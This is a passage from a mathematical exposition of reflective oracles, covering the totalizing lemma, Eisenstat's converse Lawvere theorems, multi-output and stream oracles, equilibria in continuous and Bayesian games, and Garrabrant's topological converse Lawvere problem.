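2. Flip a fair coin. On heads, output the oracle's answer and stop.
3. On tails, keep the upper half of the interval if the answer was 1 and the lower half if it was 0. Then return to step 1.

*Proof.* Suppose first that the oracle's answers in successive rounds are d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. Tᵢ stops in round k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and these probabilities add up to 1. When it stops in round k, it outputs dₖ. With these answers, it therefore outputs 1 with probability

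x = d₁/2 + d₂/4 + d₃/8 + …,

which is the number with binary digits 0.d₁d₂d₃…. The intervals shrink to this same number.

Let a be the probability that Mᵢ(n) outputs 1, and b the probability that it outputs 0. If x were less than a, the upper end of the interval would eventually fall below a. The oracle would then have answered 0 at a threshold below a, which reflectivity rules out. If x were greater than 1 − b, which is P(Mᵢ(n) ≠ 0), the lower end would eventually exceed 1 − b. The oracle would then have answered 1 at a threshold above 1 − b, which reflectivity also rules out. So x lies between a and 1 − b.

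If some answers are random, x is random too, and Tᵢ outputs 1 with a probability equal to the average of x. This average also lies between a and 1 − b. Tᵢ therefore outputs 1 with probability at least a and 0 with probability at least b. ∎

If Mᵢ(n) halts with probability 1 and outputs a bit, then a = 1 − b and Tᵢ(n) has the same output probabilities as Mᵢ(n). The conversion doesn't require us to know which programs meet this condition.

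Tᵢ halts because it never runs Mᵢ. Wyeth and colleagues make this point about their version, which uses only the machine's description to run the binary search. Tᵢ stops after two rounds on average, however long Mᵢ would take.

### A program that loops half the time

Consider again the machine M that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise loops forever. Any completion must give the output 1 a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. Suppose the oracle's cutoff for M is 0.6, so it answers 1 at thresholds below 0.6 and 0 at thresholds above. The totalized machine T then proceeds as follows.

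| Round | Interval | Midpoint | Answer | Probability of stopping in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.5625 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 0.59375 | 1 | 1/32 |

The answers are the binary digits of 0.6 (0.10011001…). After five rounds, T has output 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 0.59375 and 0 with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375. It is still running with probability 1/32. With more rounds, the probabilities of outputting 1 and 0 approach 0.6 and 0.4. The oracle has assigned 0.3 of the missing 0.5 to the output 1 and 0.2 to the output 0.

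The midpoints are all fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, so T never queries 0.6 itself. If the cutoff were 0.5, the first answer could be random, but the digits would be 1000… or 0111…, both binary expansions of 1/2.

Leike and colleagues call completion consistent, meaning that machines that run other machines are completed in the same way. This is true if the outer machine runs the totalized version T. If the outer machine simulates M directly, the oracle answers separate queries about the outer machine and may divide the missing probability differently.

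### The list and its diagonal

William Lawvere's fixed-point theorem of 1969 generalizes the diagonal argument. Suppose that f lists every function from a set X to a set Y, using the elements of X as indices. Then every function h from Y to itself has a fixed point, because the function that sends x to h(f(x)(x)) must be on the list at some index i, and so f(i)(i) = h(f(i)(i)). If Y is {0, 1}, the function that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point, so the list can't exist. If Y is [0, 1] and we consider only continuous functions, Brouwer's theorem guarantees the fixed points, so the diagonal argument no longer rules out a list. The converse question is whether a list exists when every such h has a fixed point. The original question concerns topological spaces, and Eisenstat answers a version about computation.

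**Converse Lawvere theorem for reflective oracles.** For every reflective oracle, there is an oracle-computable list f that contains every oracle-computable function from the natural numbers to [0, 1].

*Proof.* Let f(i)(n) be the probability that Tᵢ(n) outputs 1. One program computes the whole list: given i and n, it writes out the code of Tᵢ and runs it on n. Now let g be any oracle-computable function. Some machine Mᵢ halts with probability 1 on every n, outputting 1 with probability g(n) and 0 with probability 1 − g(n). By the totalizing lemma, f(i)(n) is at least g(n) and 1 − f(i)(n) is at least 1 − g(n). So f(i)(n) = g(n) for every n. ∎

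The diagonal function 1 − f(n)(n) is oracle-computable too. A program can run Tₙ on n and output the opposite bit. This program is some Mᵢ, so the function is on the list at i, and

f(i)(i) = 1 − f(i)(i).

The solution is 1/2, so the program outputs a fair coin flip when given its own index.

On input i, the program runs Tᵢ(i), which first queries the oracle about the program itself, with threshold 1/2. If the answer is 1, Tᵢ outputs 1 with probability 1/2. The rest of the time, it continues in the upper half, where every answer is 0, so it outputs 0. If the first answer is 0, the outputs are reversed. Either way, Tᵢ outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and so does the program. The oracle's answer at the threshold can therefore have any probability. For the liar machine, that probability must be exactly 1/2 because the machine bases its output on a single call.

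Other diagonal functions have other fixed points. If a program runs Tₙ on n twice and outputs 1 only if both results are 0, its probability y of outputting 1 on its own index satisfies y = (1 − y)². The only solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382.

A function with a jump could bring back the contradiction. Suppose g(n) were 0 when f(n)(n) is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If g were f(m) for some m, then g(m) would have to be 0 if it were at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, which is impossible, so g is not oracle-computable. A program trying to compute g can query the oracle about Tₙ(n) with threshold 1/2, but when the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random.

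The deterministic oracle-computable functions are the entries in the list whose values are all 0 or 1. But no deterministic program with the oracle can list exactly these entries. If one could, the original diagonal argument would apply to the shorter list, because its functions never take the value 1/2.

For prediction, a totalized machine takes the string of bits so far and outputs a forecast of the next bit. Multiplying the forecasts along a string gives the probability of the whole string, so each machine defines a measure over infinite sequences. Kusum uses the list of these measures in place of the missing list of computable ones. The list contains every measure that a program can compute from the forecasts of a measure already on it. In the proof, a random answer at a threshold can lead two searches to different approximations of the same forecast, so Kusum's program stores each approximation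 and reuses it whenever the same request recurs. The list supplies the candidates for a prior over all the strategies that players with the oracle could follow.

### Programs that know their own index

Eisenstat also proves a stronger theorem, in which the function we look for may depend on the index where we look for it. Let e be a rule that assigns a function e(i) to every index i, and suppose that one program with the oracle computes e(i)(n) from i and n. A list is ubiquitous if, for every such rule e, there is some index i at which the list's i-th function agrees with e(i).

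**Ubiquitous converse Lawvere theorem.** For every reflective oracle, there is an oracle-computable list f such that, for every oracle-computable rule e, some index i satisfies f(i) = e(i).

*Proof.* Use the same list f. For each i, an ordinary program can write the code of a machine that always halts and computes e(i). By Kleene's recursion theorem, the result behind quining, there is an i for which this machine behaves exactly like Mᵢ. So Mᵢ halts with probability 1 on every input and computes e(i). By the totalizing lemma, Tᵢ has the same output probabilities, which means that f(i) = e(i). ∎

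The converse Lawvere theorem is the special case of the ubiquitous theorem in which e(i) is the same function for every i. The general version helps when a program must refer to itself. Suppose f(i)(n) is the probability that player i cooperates with player n, and we want a player who cooperates with each opponent as often as that opponent cooperates with it. Then e(i)(n) = f(n)(i). For a fixed k, the converse Lawvere theorem gives a program that computes f(n)(k) for every n, but the program's index may not be k. If it isn't, the program copies how opponents treat player k, not how they treat the program itself. The ubiquitous theorem gives an index i with f(i)(n) = f(n)(i) for every n.

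### Brouwer's theorem from the list

Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous function h from the cube [0, 1]ᵐ to itself has a fixed point. Eisenstat derives the theorem from the list by generalizing the diagonal argument for 1 − f(n)(n).

1. Write down a table that describes h. For each box with rational corners and each interval with rational ends, the table records whether a given coordinate of h sends the whole box into the interval. Suppose a program has this table and can compare the coordinates of a point y with rational thresholds. It can then output 1 with probability equal to any chosen coordinate of h(y).
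2. Take a reflective oracle for machines that can also read the table. The existence proof still works, because a table lookup is one more kind of step with a definite result.
3. Let f be this oracle's list. Read each number n as a code for m indices n₁, …, nₘ, and let y(n) be the point with coordinates f(n₁)(n), …, f(nₘ)(n). The oracle's answers about these entries supply the comparisons that the program for h needs, so each coordinate of h(y(n)) is an oracle-computable function of n.
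4. These m functions are therefore on the list, at some indices i₁, …, iₘ. Let i be the number that codes these indices. Then y(i) = h(y(i)), so y(i) is a fixed point of h. ∎

The program in step 1 narrows an interval around its target, as Tᵢ does, but it can't always halve the interval. If the target is exactly at the midpoint, even a tiny box around y may map to both sides of the midpoint. The program therefore keeps either the lower two-thirds or the upper two-thirds of the interval. These parts overlap, so the image of a small enough box fits inside one of them. The program then stops with probability 1/3, and if it stops, it outputs 0 if it kept the lower part and 1 if it kept the upper part.

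Eisenstat calls the derivation circular, because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's. But the derivation shows that a fixed-point theorem of this kind is hard to avoid, because any proof that reflective oracles exist for machines with an arbitrary table also yields Brouwer's theorem.

### Which functions are on the list

The list differs from oracle to oracle and is complete only for programs that use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that every reflective oracle's list includes every probability measure that an ordinary program can estimate to any accuracy. Their program samples each new symbol using the ratio of two string probabilities. It may run forever after a string of probability 0, but this doesn't change the measure, because every continuation of that string also has probability 0, whatever forecasts the oracle fills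 in.

Every other function is on some oracle's list. Let M be a machine that loops forever on every input and never calls the oracle, and let g be any function from the natural numbers to [0, 1]. For each n, set the answers to the queries (M, n, p) to 1 if p is below g(n) and 0 if p is above it. These queries form a closed set, and the answers are reflective because M never outputs anything. By the corollary on closed sets, some full reflective oracle gives these answers, and the totalized version of M computes g with this oracle. For example, g(n) could be 1 if the n-th ordinary program halts and 0 if it doesn't.

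No oracle's list contains every function, because there are only countably many machines. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any measures besides those that ordinary programs can estimate are on every oracle's list.

### Outputs with more than two values

For a machine with three possible outputs, a, b and c, we could ask an ordinary reflective oracle a separate yes-or-no question about whether the machine gives each output. If the machine halts with probability 1, the oracle's three cutoffs are the true probabilities and add up to 1. The cutoffs need not add up to 1 if the machine may run forever. Suppose it outputs a with probability 0.3, outputs b with probability 0.2, and otherwise loops. The cutoffs can then be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 for a, from 0.2 to 0.7 for b, and from 0 to 0.5 for c. Since the three questions concern different machines, the cutoffs could all be at their lower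 bounds, for a total of 0.5, or all at their upper bounds, for a total of 2.

Wyeth and colleagues therefore build the sum into the definition. Each query names an output as well as a threshold. For each machine and input, there must be a number q for every output, with the following properties:

- The numbers add up to 1.
- Each output's q is at least the probability that the machine produces that output.
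- For each output, the oracle answers 1 at thresholds below q and 0 at thresholds above it.

The upper bounds then follow. In the example, b and c must receive at least 0.2 between them, so a can receive at most 0.8.

The existence proof needs only a different space for eval. The forecast for each machine is now a point of the simplex, the set of all probability distributions over the outputs. For three outputs, this is a triangle whose corners represent certainty of a, b or c. The simplex is compact and convex, so the oracle space is too. Acceptable responses also stay in the simplex. A machine that halts with a valid output gets the corner for that output, and one that halts with anything else may get any point of the simplex. For a coin flip or an oracle call, the rule averages two points of the simplex, which gives another point in it. The closed-graph argument works for each output separately,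 so the theorem gives a fixed point as before.

To sample from the completed distribution, a program uses binary search to find increasing lower estimates of each q. Whenever the estimate for an output rises, the program assigns that output an unused piece of the unit interval, with length equal to the rise. It also draws the binary digits of a random number and stops when they place the number inside an assigned piece. Because the q's add up to 1, the pieces fit in the interval and eventually cover almost every point, so the program halts with probability 1. If the total were smaller, the program could run forever.

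The diagonal argument also works for three outputs. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program takes an index n, runs the totalized n-th program on n, and plays the move that beats the result. When n is its own index, it plays paper as often as rock and scissors as often as paper, so it plays each move with probability 1/3, which is the game's equilibrium strategy.

### Step oracles and the looser definition

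Leike and colleagues' looser definition doesn't require a single cutoff. If a machine loops forever, their oracle could answer 1 with probability 1/2 at every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. The answers in the binary search would then be fair coin flips, and the limit would be uniformly distributed over [0, 1]. Because the limit can vary between searches, Leike and colleagues define the completed probability of the output 1 as the average limit, which is 1/2 here.

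The totalizing procedure already produces this average, since its proof uses only the conditions that both definitions share. A program can also find the average exactly in the limit. Wyeth and colleagues observe that the totalized machine halts with probability 1, so the oracle has a definite cutoff for it, and a second binary search converges to that cutoff.

For outputs of 0 and 1, a program with the looser kind of oracle can even simulate a step oracle. To answer a query about M, the program rewrites M so that all its oracle calls go to the simulated oracle, totalizes the rewritten machine, and queries the real oracle about the result. The totalized machine always halts, so the answers have a single cutoff. By the totalizing lemma, this cutoff lies between the probability that M outputs 1 and the probability that M doesn't output 0 when M runs with the simulated oracle. The simulated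 oracle is therefore a step reflective oracle.

The looser definition makes it slightly easier to prove that a computer can approximate some reflective oracle, but it doesn't extend easily to more than two outputs. With three outputs, we could average the limit of a separate search for each one, but the averages might not add up to 1. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use the step definition when there are more than two outputs.

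### Players with different sets of actions

Players in a game may have different actions, and a player's environment produces observations instead of actions. To handle these different outputs, Wyeth and colleagues use one oracle with types. They divide the outputs into sets, one for each type, and require the q's to add up to 1 within each set. We can't simply give each set its own oracle, because each oracle would have to answer questions about machines that use the others.

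Every machine then has one completion for each type, and the oracle treats an output of the wrong type like a failure to halt. Suppose the actions are left and right, the observations are red and green, and a machine outputs left with probability 0.6 and red with probability 0.4. As a player, it must choose left with probability at least 0.6, and the oracle divides the remaining 0.4 between left and right. As an environment, it must show red with probability at least 0.4, and the oracle divides the remaining 0.6 between red and green. A query doesn't have to state the type separately, because the output in the query belongs to only one set.

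In the existence proof, the forecast for each machine is now a list of distributions, one for each type. The set of such lists is a product of simplexes, so it is still compact and convex, and the rest of the proof is essentially unchanged.

### Streams of bits

Fallenstein's multibit oracles of January 2015 handle machines that write an endless stream of bits and can't erase them. A query concerns the probability that the stream begins with a given string. The forecast eval(M) is a probability distribution over infinite streams, so the forecast for any string equals the sum of the forecasts for its two one-bit extensions. The forecast for each string must also be at least the probability that M writes it. If M writes 01 and then loops forever, the forecast for 01 is 1, but the oracle may divide that probability between 010 and 011 in any way.

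These oracles make it simple to define a prior that favours short programs. A machine picks a program at random, with a higher probability for shorter ones, and runs it. If that program stops producing bits, the oracle fills in the rest of the stream. With the first machine version of the oracle, Fallenstein needed several tricks to handle such programs.

In the same post, Fallenstein reports that Marcello Herreshoff had shown how to construct a multibit oracle from a single-bit one. The post doesn't give the construction but says that it uses three different tricks. A simple example shows why the obvious method fails. Let M write 10 with probability 1/2 and otherwise loop without writing anything. We could try to forecast M's stream one bit at a time, using two single-bit programs:

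- The program F runs M and outputs its first bit. It outputs 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise loops, so the oracle may complete the probability of 1 as 1/2.
- The program S predicts the second bit when the first is 1. It runs M until M writes a string that starts with 1, then outputs the second bit. It outputs 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise loops, so the oracle may complete the probability of 0 as 1/2.

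Multiplying these forecasts gives the string 10 a probability of 1/4, although M writes it with probability 1/2. F and S both lose half their probability to the same loop, so the product counts this loss twice.

Fallenstein and colleagues later avoided the problem by redefining a program for a stream as one that takes the bits so far as input and outputs only the next bit. The oracle completes each forecast separately, and multiplying the completed forecasts always gives a proper distribution over streams. Leike and colleagues, Kusum, and Wyeth and colleagues all define sequences this way.

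The new format still covers every computable measure, but it leaves out some semimeasures. Leike and colleagues cite a theorem that, for some semimeasures, a program can approximate the string probabilities from below, but no program can approximate the conditional probability of the next bit from below. No ordinary next-bit program therefore has exactly those output probabilities.

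## Continuous strategies and spaces of functions

Every oracle described so far answers countably many queries, and almost every player chooses from finitely many actions. In many games, a player has a continuum of actions, such as every price or every position on a line, or has private information that can take a continuum of values. Existence proofs then need assumptions about continuity and measurability, and some games that violate them have no equilibrium. Games in which players respond to each other's whole strategies also need a well-behaved space of functions.

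Glicksberg, Sion and Wolfe, Simon, Hellman and Aumann proved the results discussed here about games or function spaces in general, not about reflective oracles.

### A continuum of actions

If a player chooses a number from 0 to 1, a mixed strategy is a probability measure on the interval. Glicksberg applied his fixed-point theorem to such games in the same 1952 paper.

**Theorem (Glicksberg).** Suppose a game has finitely many players, each player's set of actions is a non-empty compact Hausdorff space, and each payoff is a continuous function of the list of actions. Then the game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies.

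The proof needs a topology in which the set of mixed strategies is compact and expected payoffs are continuous. The weak topology has both properties. In it, mixed strategies μₙ converge to μ if, for every continuous function g, the average of g under μₙ converges to its average under μ. For example, choosing 1/n with certainty converges to choosing 0 with certainty. If we measured distance by the largest difference in the probability of any event, each of these strategies would be at distance 1 from choosing 0.

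The averages of x, x², x³ and so on determine a probability measure on the interval, and measures converge weakly exactly when each of these averages converges. A mixed strategy, like an oracle, can therefore be treated as an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. The possible lists form a compact, convex subset of a countable product of intervals.

For two players, the Weierstrass approximation theorem gives a polynomial in x and y as close as we like to a continuous payoff u(x, y). The polynomial's expected value is a finite sum of products of the players' averages, so it is continuous in both strategies, and the expected value of u is therefore continuous too. This means that best responses exist. Their graph is closed because if μₙ is a best response to νₙ, it does at least as well as any fixed action x against νₙ, and this inequality still holds in the limit. Mixtures of best responses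 are also best responses, so the fixed-point theorem applies.

Agents that use a reflective oracle to compare actions one at a time would never finish comparing a continuum of actions, but they can reach an approximate equilibrium. If the payoffs are continuous on the unit interval, we can choose a finite grid so fine that every action has a grid action whose payoff differs by at most ε, whatever the other players do. The agents then play an equilibrium of the game restricted to the grid, and no player can gain more than ε by switching to an action off the grid.

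### A game without a value

In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe showed that a zero-sum game on the unit square may have no equilibrium if the payoff jumps. Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both from 0 to 1. Player 2 then pays player 1 the amount

- −1 if x < y < x + 1/2,
- 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2,
- 1 otherwise.

The highest average payment that player 1 can guarantee is the lower value, 1/3. The lowest limit that player 2 can put on it is the upper value, 3/7. An equilibrium would make the two values equal.

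The lower value is 1/3. Player 1 guarantees this by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. For example, if y is between 0 and 1/2, the three payments are −1, 1 and 1. To see that no strategy guarantees more, let m be the probability that x is below 1/2.

- If m is at most 1/3, player 2 chooses y = 1. Player 1 receives 1 only when x is below 1/2 and never receives a positive payment otherwise, so the average is at most 1/3.
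- If m is above 1/3, player 2 chooses y just below 1/2, close enough that x is still below y with probability greater than 1/3. Player 1 receives −1 in those cases and at most 1 in the others, so the average is below 1/3.

**The upper value.** Player 2 limits the average payment to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. To see that no strategy does better, let c be the probability that y = 1, and b the probability that y is strictly between 0 and 1/2.

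- If c is at most 4/7, player 1 chooses x = 1 and receives 1 whenever y is below 1. The average is 1 − c, which is at least 3/7.
- If c is above 4/7 and b is at most 1/7, player 1 chooses x = 0. The average is at least c − b, which is above 3/7.
- If c is above 4/7 and b is above 1/7, player 1 chooses x just below 1/2, so that y is below x with probability greater than 1/7. Player 1 receives 1 when y is below x or equal to 1, which together have probability above 5/7. The average is therefore above 5/7 − 2/7 = 3/7.

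The values differ by 2/21, so there isn't even an approximate equilibrium in which neither player could gain as much as 1/21 by changing strategy. Both arguments rely on choosing a number just below 1/2. These choices converge weakly to 1/2, but the payments don't converge to the payment at 1/2.

Restricting both players to a grid with spacing 1/(4k) gives a finite game, which agents with a reflective oracle can play. The grid contains all the numbers used in the two guaranteeing strategies, so the finite game has a value between 1/3 and 3/7. No matter how fine the grid is, at least one player would gain at least 1/21 by choosing a number outside it.

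A program can't compute these payoffs from the digits of x and y, because it would compare digits forever when x = y. If a program reads two infinite bit streams and halts with probability 1 on every pair of streams, its output probability is a continuous function of the streams, for the same reason that output probabilities are continuous in the oracle's answers. The space of streams is compact, so Glicksberg's theorem applies to every game whose payoffs such a program computes.

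### A continuum of queries

We can also let machines read an infinite sequence z of bits and allow queries about what a machine does when it reads z. There are then uncountably many queries, but the product of intervals is still compact by Tychonoff's theorem. As long as a machine makes only finitely many different oracle calls within T steps on a given z, its output probabilities still vary continuously with the answers. Glicksberg's theorem then gives a reflective oracle, but its average answers may not be well defined.

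Let z be a sequence of coin flips that is infinite in both directions, and let z⁺ be z shifted by one place. The machine S, reading z, queries the oracle on whether S reading z⁺ outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x(z) be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the threshold-1/2 query about S reading z. One reflective solution is x(z) = 1/2 for every z. Another alternates between 0 and 1 along each chain of shifted sequences, so that x(z⁺) = 1 − x(z). Periodic sequences, which have total probability 0, can keep the value 1/2. Each chain allows two alternating patterns, and the axiom of choice lets us pick one for every chain.

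The alternating solution is not measurable, meaning the set of sequences with x(z) = 1 has no well-defined probability. Shifting z twice leaves x(z) unchanged. By a theorem of ergodic theory, a measurable function of independent coin flips with this property is constant except on a set of probability 0. But each shift swaps the values 0 and 1, so x can't be constant in this sense. A machine that drew z at random and then ran S would therefore have no defined output probability.

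Allowing only measurable oracles would create a different problem for the proof. For each finite set H of sequences, let the oracle answer 1 with certainty about sequences in H and 0 about all others. As H grows, the answer about each sequence eventually becomes 1, so these oracles converge in the product topology to one that always answers 1. The average answer about a random sequence is 0 for every H but 1 for the limit oracle, so the output probability of a machine that queries a random sequence is not continuous in the oracle. This can't happen when a machine draws its queries from a countable list, because finitely many of them carry almost all the probability.

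In the weak topology, averages of an oracle's answers are continuous, but averages of products of answers are not. Suppose the n-th oracle answers with the n-th bit of z. Over any fixed event, the average of these answers tends to 1/2 as n grows, so they converge weakly to 1/2. A machine that asks the same question twice and outputs 1 if both answers are 1 will output 1 half the time with each of these oracles. With the limit oracle, whose two answers are independent fair coin flips, it outputs 1 a quarter of the time.

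### Players with private information

In a Bayesian game, each player first receives private information, called a type, and a strategy assigns a mixed action to each type. Strategies must be measurable, or expected payoffs would be undefined.

The problem with products returns when types are correlated. Suppose two players observe the same random sequence of bits, and each plays its n-th bit. They always match. As n grows, each strategy converges weakly to a fair coin flip, but two independent flips match only half the time. In 1985 Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber found a condition that prevents this. If the joint distribution of types has a density relative to the distribution in which each player's type is drawn independently, and each player has finitely many actions, a measurable equilibrium exists. Two players who always observe the same continuous signal violate the condition.

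Robert Simon gave a counterexample in 2003. His game has three players with two actions each, and its states are two-way infinite sequences of coin flips. Each player considers only finitely many states possible. The game has many equilibria if we accept the axiom of choice, but none are measurable. The difficulty comes from infinite chains of linked types, as it does in S, but S has a measurable solution in which everyone simply randomizes.

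Ziv Hellman strengthened this result in 2014 with a game for two players, each with two actions, and a continuum of states. For small enough ε, every pair of measurable strategies leaves some player able to gain more than ε at some types by changing actions. The gain is measured at each type separately, not averaged over all types.

A measurable selection chooses one point from each set F(t) so that the choice is a measurable function of t. A theorem of Kazimierz Kuratowski and Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski guarantees one if the sets are non-empty closed subsets of a complete separable metric space and, for every open set U, the set of t for which F(t) meets U is measurable. A single player facing fixed measurable strategies can therefore choose a measurable best response. With finitely many actions, the player can list them in a fixed order and take the first that is a best response.

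This doesn't produce an equilibrium, because choices at linked types must be consistent with each other. For S, at each non-periodic z, some alternating solutions take the value 0 and others take the value 1. Choosing 0 everywhere is a measurable selection from these values, but it is not a solution.

If its oracle has only countably many queries, a program that reads its type as a bit stream always plays a measurable strategy, because its probability of choosing an action is a supremum of functions that each depend on finitely many bits. Such programs therefore can't play an equilibrium of Simon's game, or come within a small ε of a best response at every type in Hellman's game, whichever reflective oracle they use.

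### Strategies that take strategies as input

A player who matches the other's probability of cooperating responds to a strategy, not just to an action. We can represent this player by a function f from the other's strategy x to a probability f(x). If the players may randomize over both f and x, the probability that f(x) falls in a given range must be defined. The evaluation map, which sends (f, x) to f(x), must therefore be jointly measurable. This requires a σ-algebra on the set of functions, which is a collection of subsets that is closed under complements and countable unions and to which we can assign probabilities.

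**Theorem (Aumann, 1961).** No σ-algebra on the set of all Borel functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] makes evaluation jointly measurable.

The Borel sets of the interval are the sets built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A set's rank is the number of stages needed to build it, which is a countable ordinal. Henri Lebesgue showed that no countable ordinal bounds the ranks of all Borel sets.

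*Proof.* Suppose a σ-algebra makes evaluation measurable, and let E be the set of pairs (f, x) with f(x) = 1.

1. We can build E from countably many rectangles Aₙ × Bₙ in a countable number of stages. Each Aₙ is a set of functions and each Bₙ is a Borel set of points.
2. Fix f. The same stages build the set of points where f equals 1, starting from the sets Bₙ. Its rank is therefore below a countable bound that does not depend on f.
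3. Every Borel set B is a set of this kind, since we can take f to be 1 on B and 0 elsewhere. The bound would then apply to all Borel sets, which contradicts Lebesgue's result. ∎

Robert Aumann also showed that the difficulty disappears if we bound the complexity of the functions. The set of continuous functions, for example, has a suitable σ-algebra.

For functions on a countable set, the σ-algebra generated by cylinder sets makes the evaluation map (f, n) ↦ f(n) measurable. A cylinder set contains all functions whose values at finitely many chosen inputs lie in given ranges. For any open set U, the pairs (f, n) with f(n) in U form the union, over the countably many inputs n, of the measurable sets {f : f(n) ∈ U} × {n}. An oracle is a function on a countable set of queries, so this σ-algebra is enough for it.

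### When a space of functions has a good topology

Glicksberg's theorem requires a compact action space and continuous payoffs. If the actions are continuous functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1], these requirements conflict.

- With pointwise convergence, evaluation is not jointly continuous. Let fₙ have a narrow spike of height 1 at 1/n and be 0 outside the interval from 0 to 2/n. Then fₙ converges to 0 at every point, but fₙ(1/n) = 1 for every n.
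- With uniform convergence, which uses the largest difference between two functions, evaluation is continuous but the space is not compact. The functions xⁿ have no subsequence that converges uniformly.

Setting the same limit on the steepness of every function resolves the conflict. For a fixed L, the functions that satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| form a compact space under uniform convergence, so Glicksberg's theorem applies to games with continuous payoffs in which players choose such functions. Players in these games cannot use strategies that respond more sharply than L allows.

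For a general space A, we would like a topology on the set Yᴬ of continuous functions from A to Y under which continuous maps from Z × A to Y correspond to continuous maps from Z to Yᴬ. A is exponentiable if such a topology exists for every Y. Brian Day and Max Kelly showed in 1970 that A is exponentiable exactly when every open neighbourhood U of a point contains a neighbourhood V of that point such that any cover of U by open sets has a finite subfamily that covers V. Among Hausdorff spaces, these are the locally compact ones, in which every point has a compact neighbourhood. The interval is therefore exponentiable, but the space of rational numbers is not. Topologists often work instead in a restricted category of spaces with an adjusted product, where all the function spaces they need exist.

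### Garrabrant's problem

In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) discusses a question he had posed earlier that year. Is there a topological space X with a continuous surjection from X to [0, 1]ˣ, the space of continuous functions from X to [0, 1]?

The points of X represent agents. The map f assigns each agent A a function f_A, its policy, where f_A(B) is the probability that A cooperates with B. Continuity of f means that a small change to an agent makes a small change to its policy. Surjectivity means that every continuous policy belongs to some agent.

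Agents can copy one another here as they can on Eisenstat's list. Because f and evaluation are continuous, for any agent A there is an agent that treats every B as B treats A. The ubiquitous version of the problem is again needed to get a fair agent, which treats each opponent as the opponent treats it. That version also allows an unfair agent, which always does the reverse. When the fair agent meets the unfair agent, both cooperate with probability 1/2.

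*A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) shows that a set can list every function from itself to Y, continuous or not, only if Y has exactly one element. This obstruction disappears for continuous functions into [0, 1], because Brouwer's theorem guarantees that every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. It returns if we replace [0, 1] with a circle, since a rotation can move every point. If some space could continuously list all continuous functions from itself to [0, 1], Brouwer's theorem in one dimension would follow from Lawvere's. Eisenstat's list answers the analogous question for functions computed with a reflective oracle, but not the topological one.

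Several natural choices of X fail, including the space of infinite bit streams, where each agent has an infinite description. Let d(x) = f(x)(x), which is continuous. Because X is compact, we can split it into finitely many pieces, each fixed by finitely many bits, so that d varies by less than 1/2 on each piece. Let q = 0 on each piece where d is never 0. On every other piece, d is 0 somewhere and therefore always below 1/2, so let q = 1. Then q is a continuous policy that never equals d. No agent a can have this policy, because q(a) would then equal f(a)(a) = d(a).

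No metric space that is a countable union of compact sets works either, which rules out Euclidean spaces and the usual curved surfaces.

1. If all points of X are isolated, every function on X is continuous, and Cantor's theorem rules out a surjection.
2. Otherwise, let Y be a sequence of distinct points in X together with its limit. Every continuous function from Y to [0, 1] extends to X, so restricting policies to Y gives a continuous surjection from X to the functions on Y.
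3. Those functions form a complete metric space in which no compact set contains a ball. But X is a countable union of compact sets, so its image is too. By Baire's theorem, such a union can't fill a complete metric space.

There is also no continuous rule r that chooses, for each policy, an agent to which the surjection f assigns that policy. Given a continuous h from [0, 1] to itself, r would choose an agent i whose policy sends each agent x to h(f(x)(x)). Then f(i)(i) = h(f(i)(i)), so f(i)(i) would be a fixed point of h that varied continuously with h. Let h₀(t) be 1/3 for t below 1/3, t for t between 1/3 and 2/3, and 2/3 for t above 2/3. Adding a tiny positive constant to h₀ leaves only a fixed point near 2/3, while subtracting one leaves only a fixed point near 1/3, so no choice of fixed point is continuous at h₀. Therefore f can't be a homeomorphism (a continuous bijection with a continuous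 inverse), because its inverse would be such a rule.

### Reflexive domains

One proposed route starts from a space X that maps continuously onto its own function space Xˣ. Suppose that [0, 1] is also a retract of X, meaning that there are continuous maps s from [0, 1] to X and r from X to [0, 1] with r(s(t)) = t for every t. For any policy q, the function x ↦ s(q(x)) belongs to Xˣ, so some agent represents it. Applying r to that agent's outputs gives q, so X would solve Garrabrant's problem.

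Spaces with the first property exist. nLab's *reflexive object* describes examples that Dana Scott built as models of the lambda calculus, a formal system in which every term can act as a function on every other. In one example, the points are sets of natural numbers, and each set acts as a list of coded instructions. In Higuchi's example, the set {14, 98} contains the instructions "always output 4" and "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". The functions that sets can represent this way are exactly those in which each output depends on finitely many elements of the input and adding elements to the input never removes an output.

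However, [0, 1] is not a retract of this space. An open set in Scott's topology that contains a set of numbers also contains all its supersets, so the only open set containing the empty set is the whole space. A continuous map to [0, 1] must then send every point arbitrarily close to the image of the empty set, so it is constant. Scott's model also has a continuous rule for choosing a representative of each function, and no solution of Garrabrant's problem can have such a rule. This route could work only with a different kind of reflexive space. Higuchi also mentions a converse to Lawvere's theorem by Jorge Soto-Andrade and Francisco Varela, but it concerns certain ordered sets, where continuity has a different meaning.

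### The 2020 preprint

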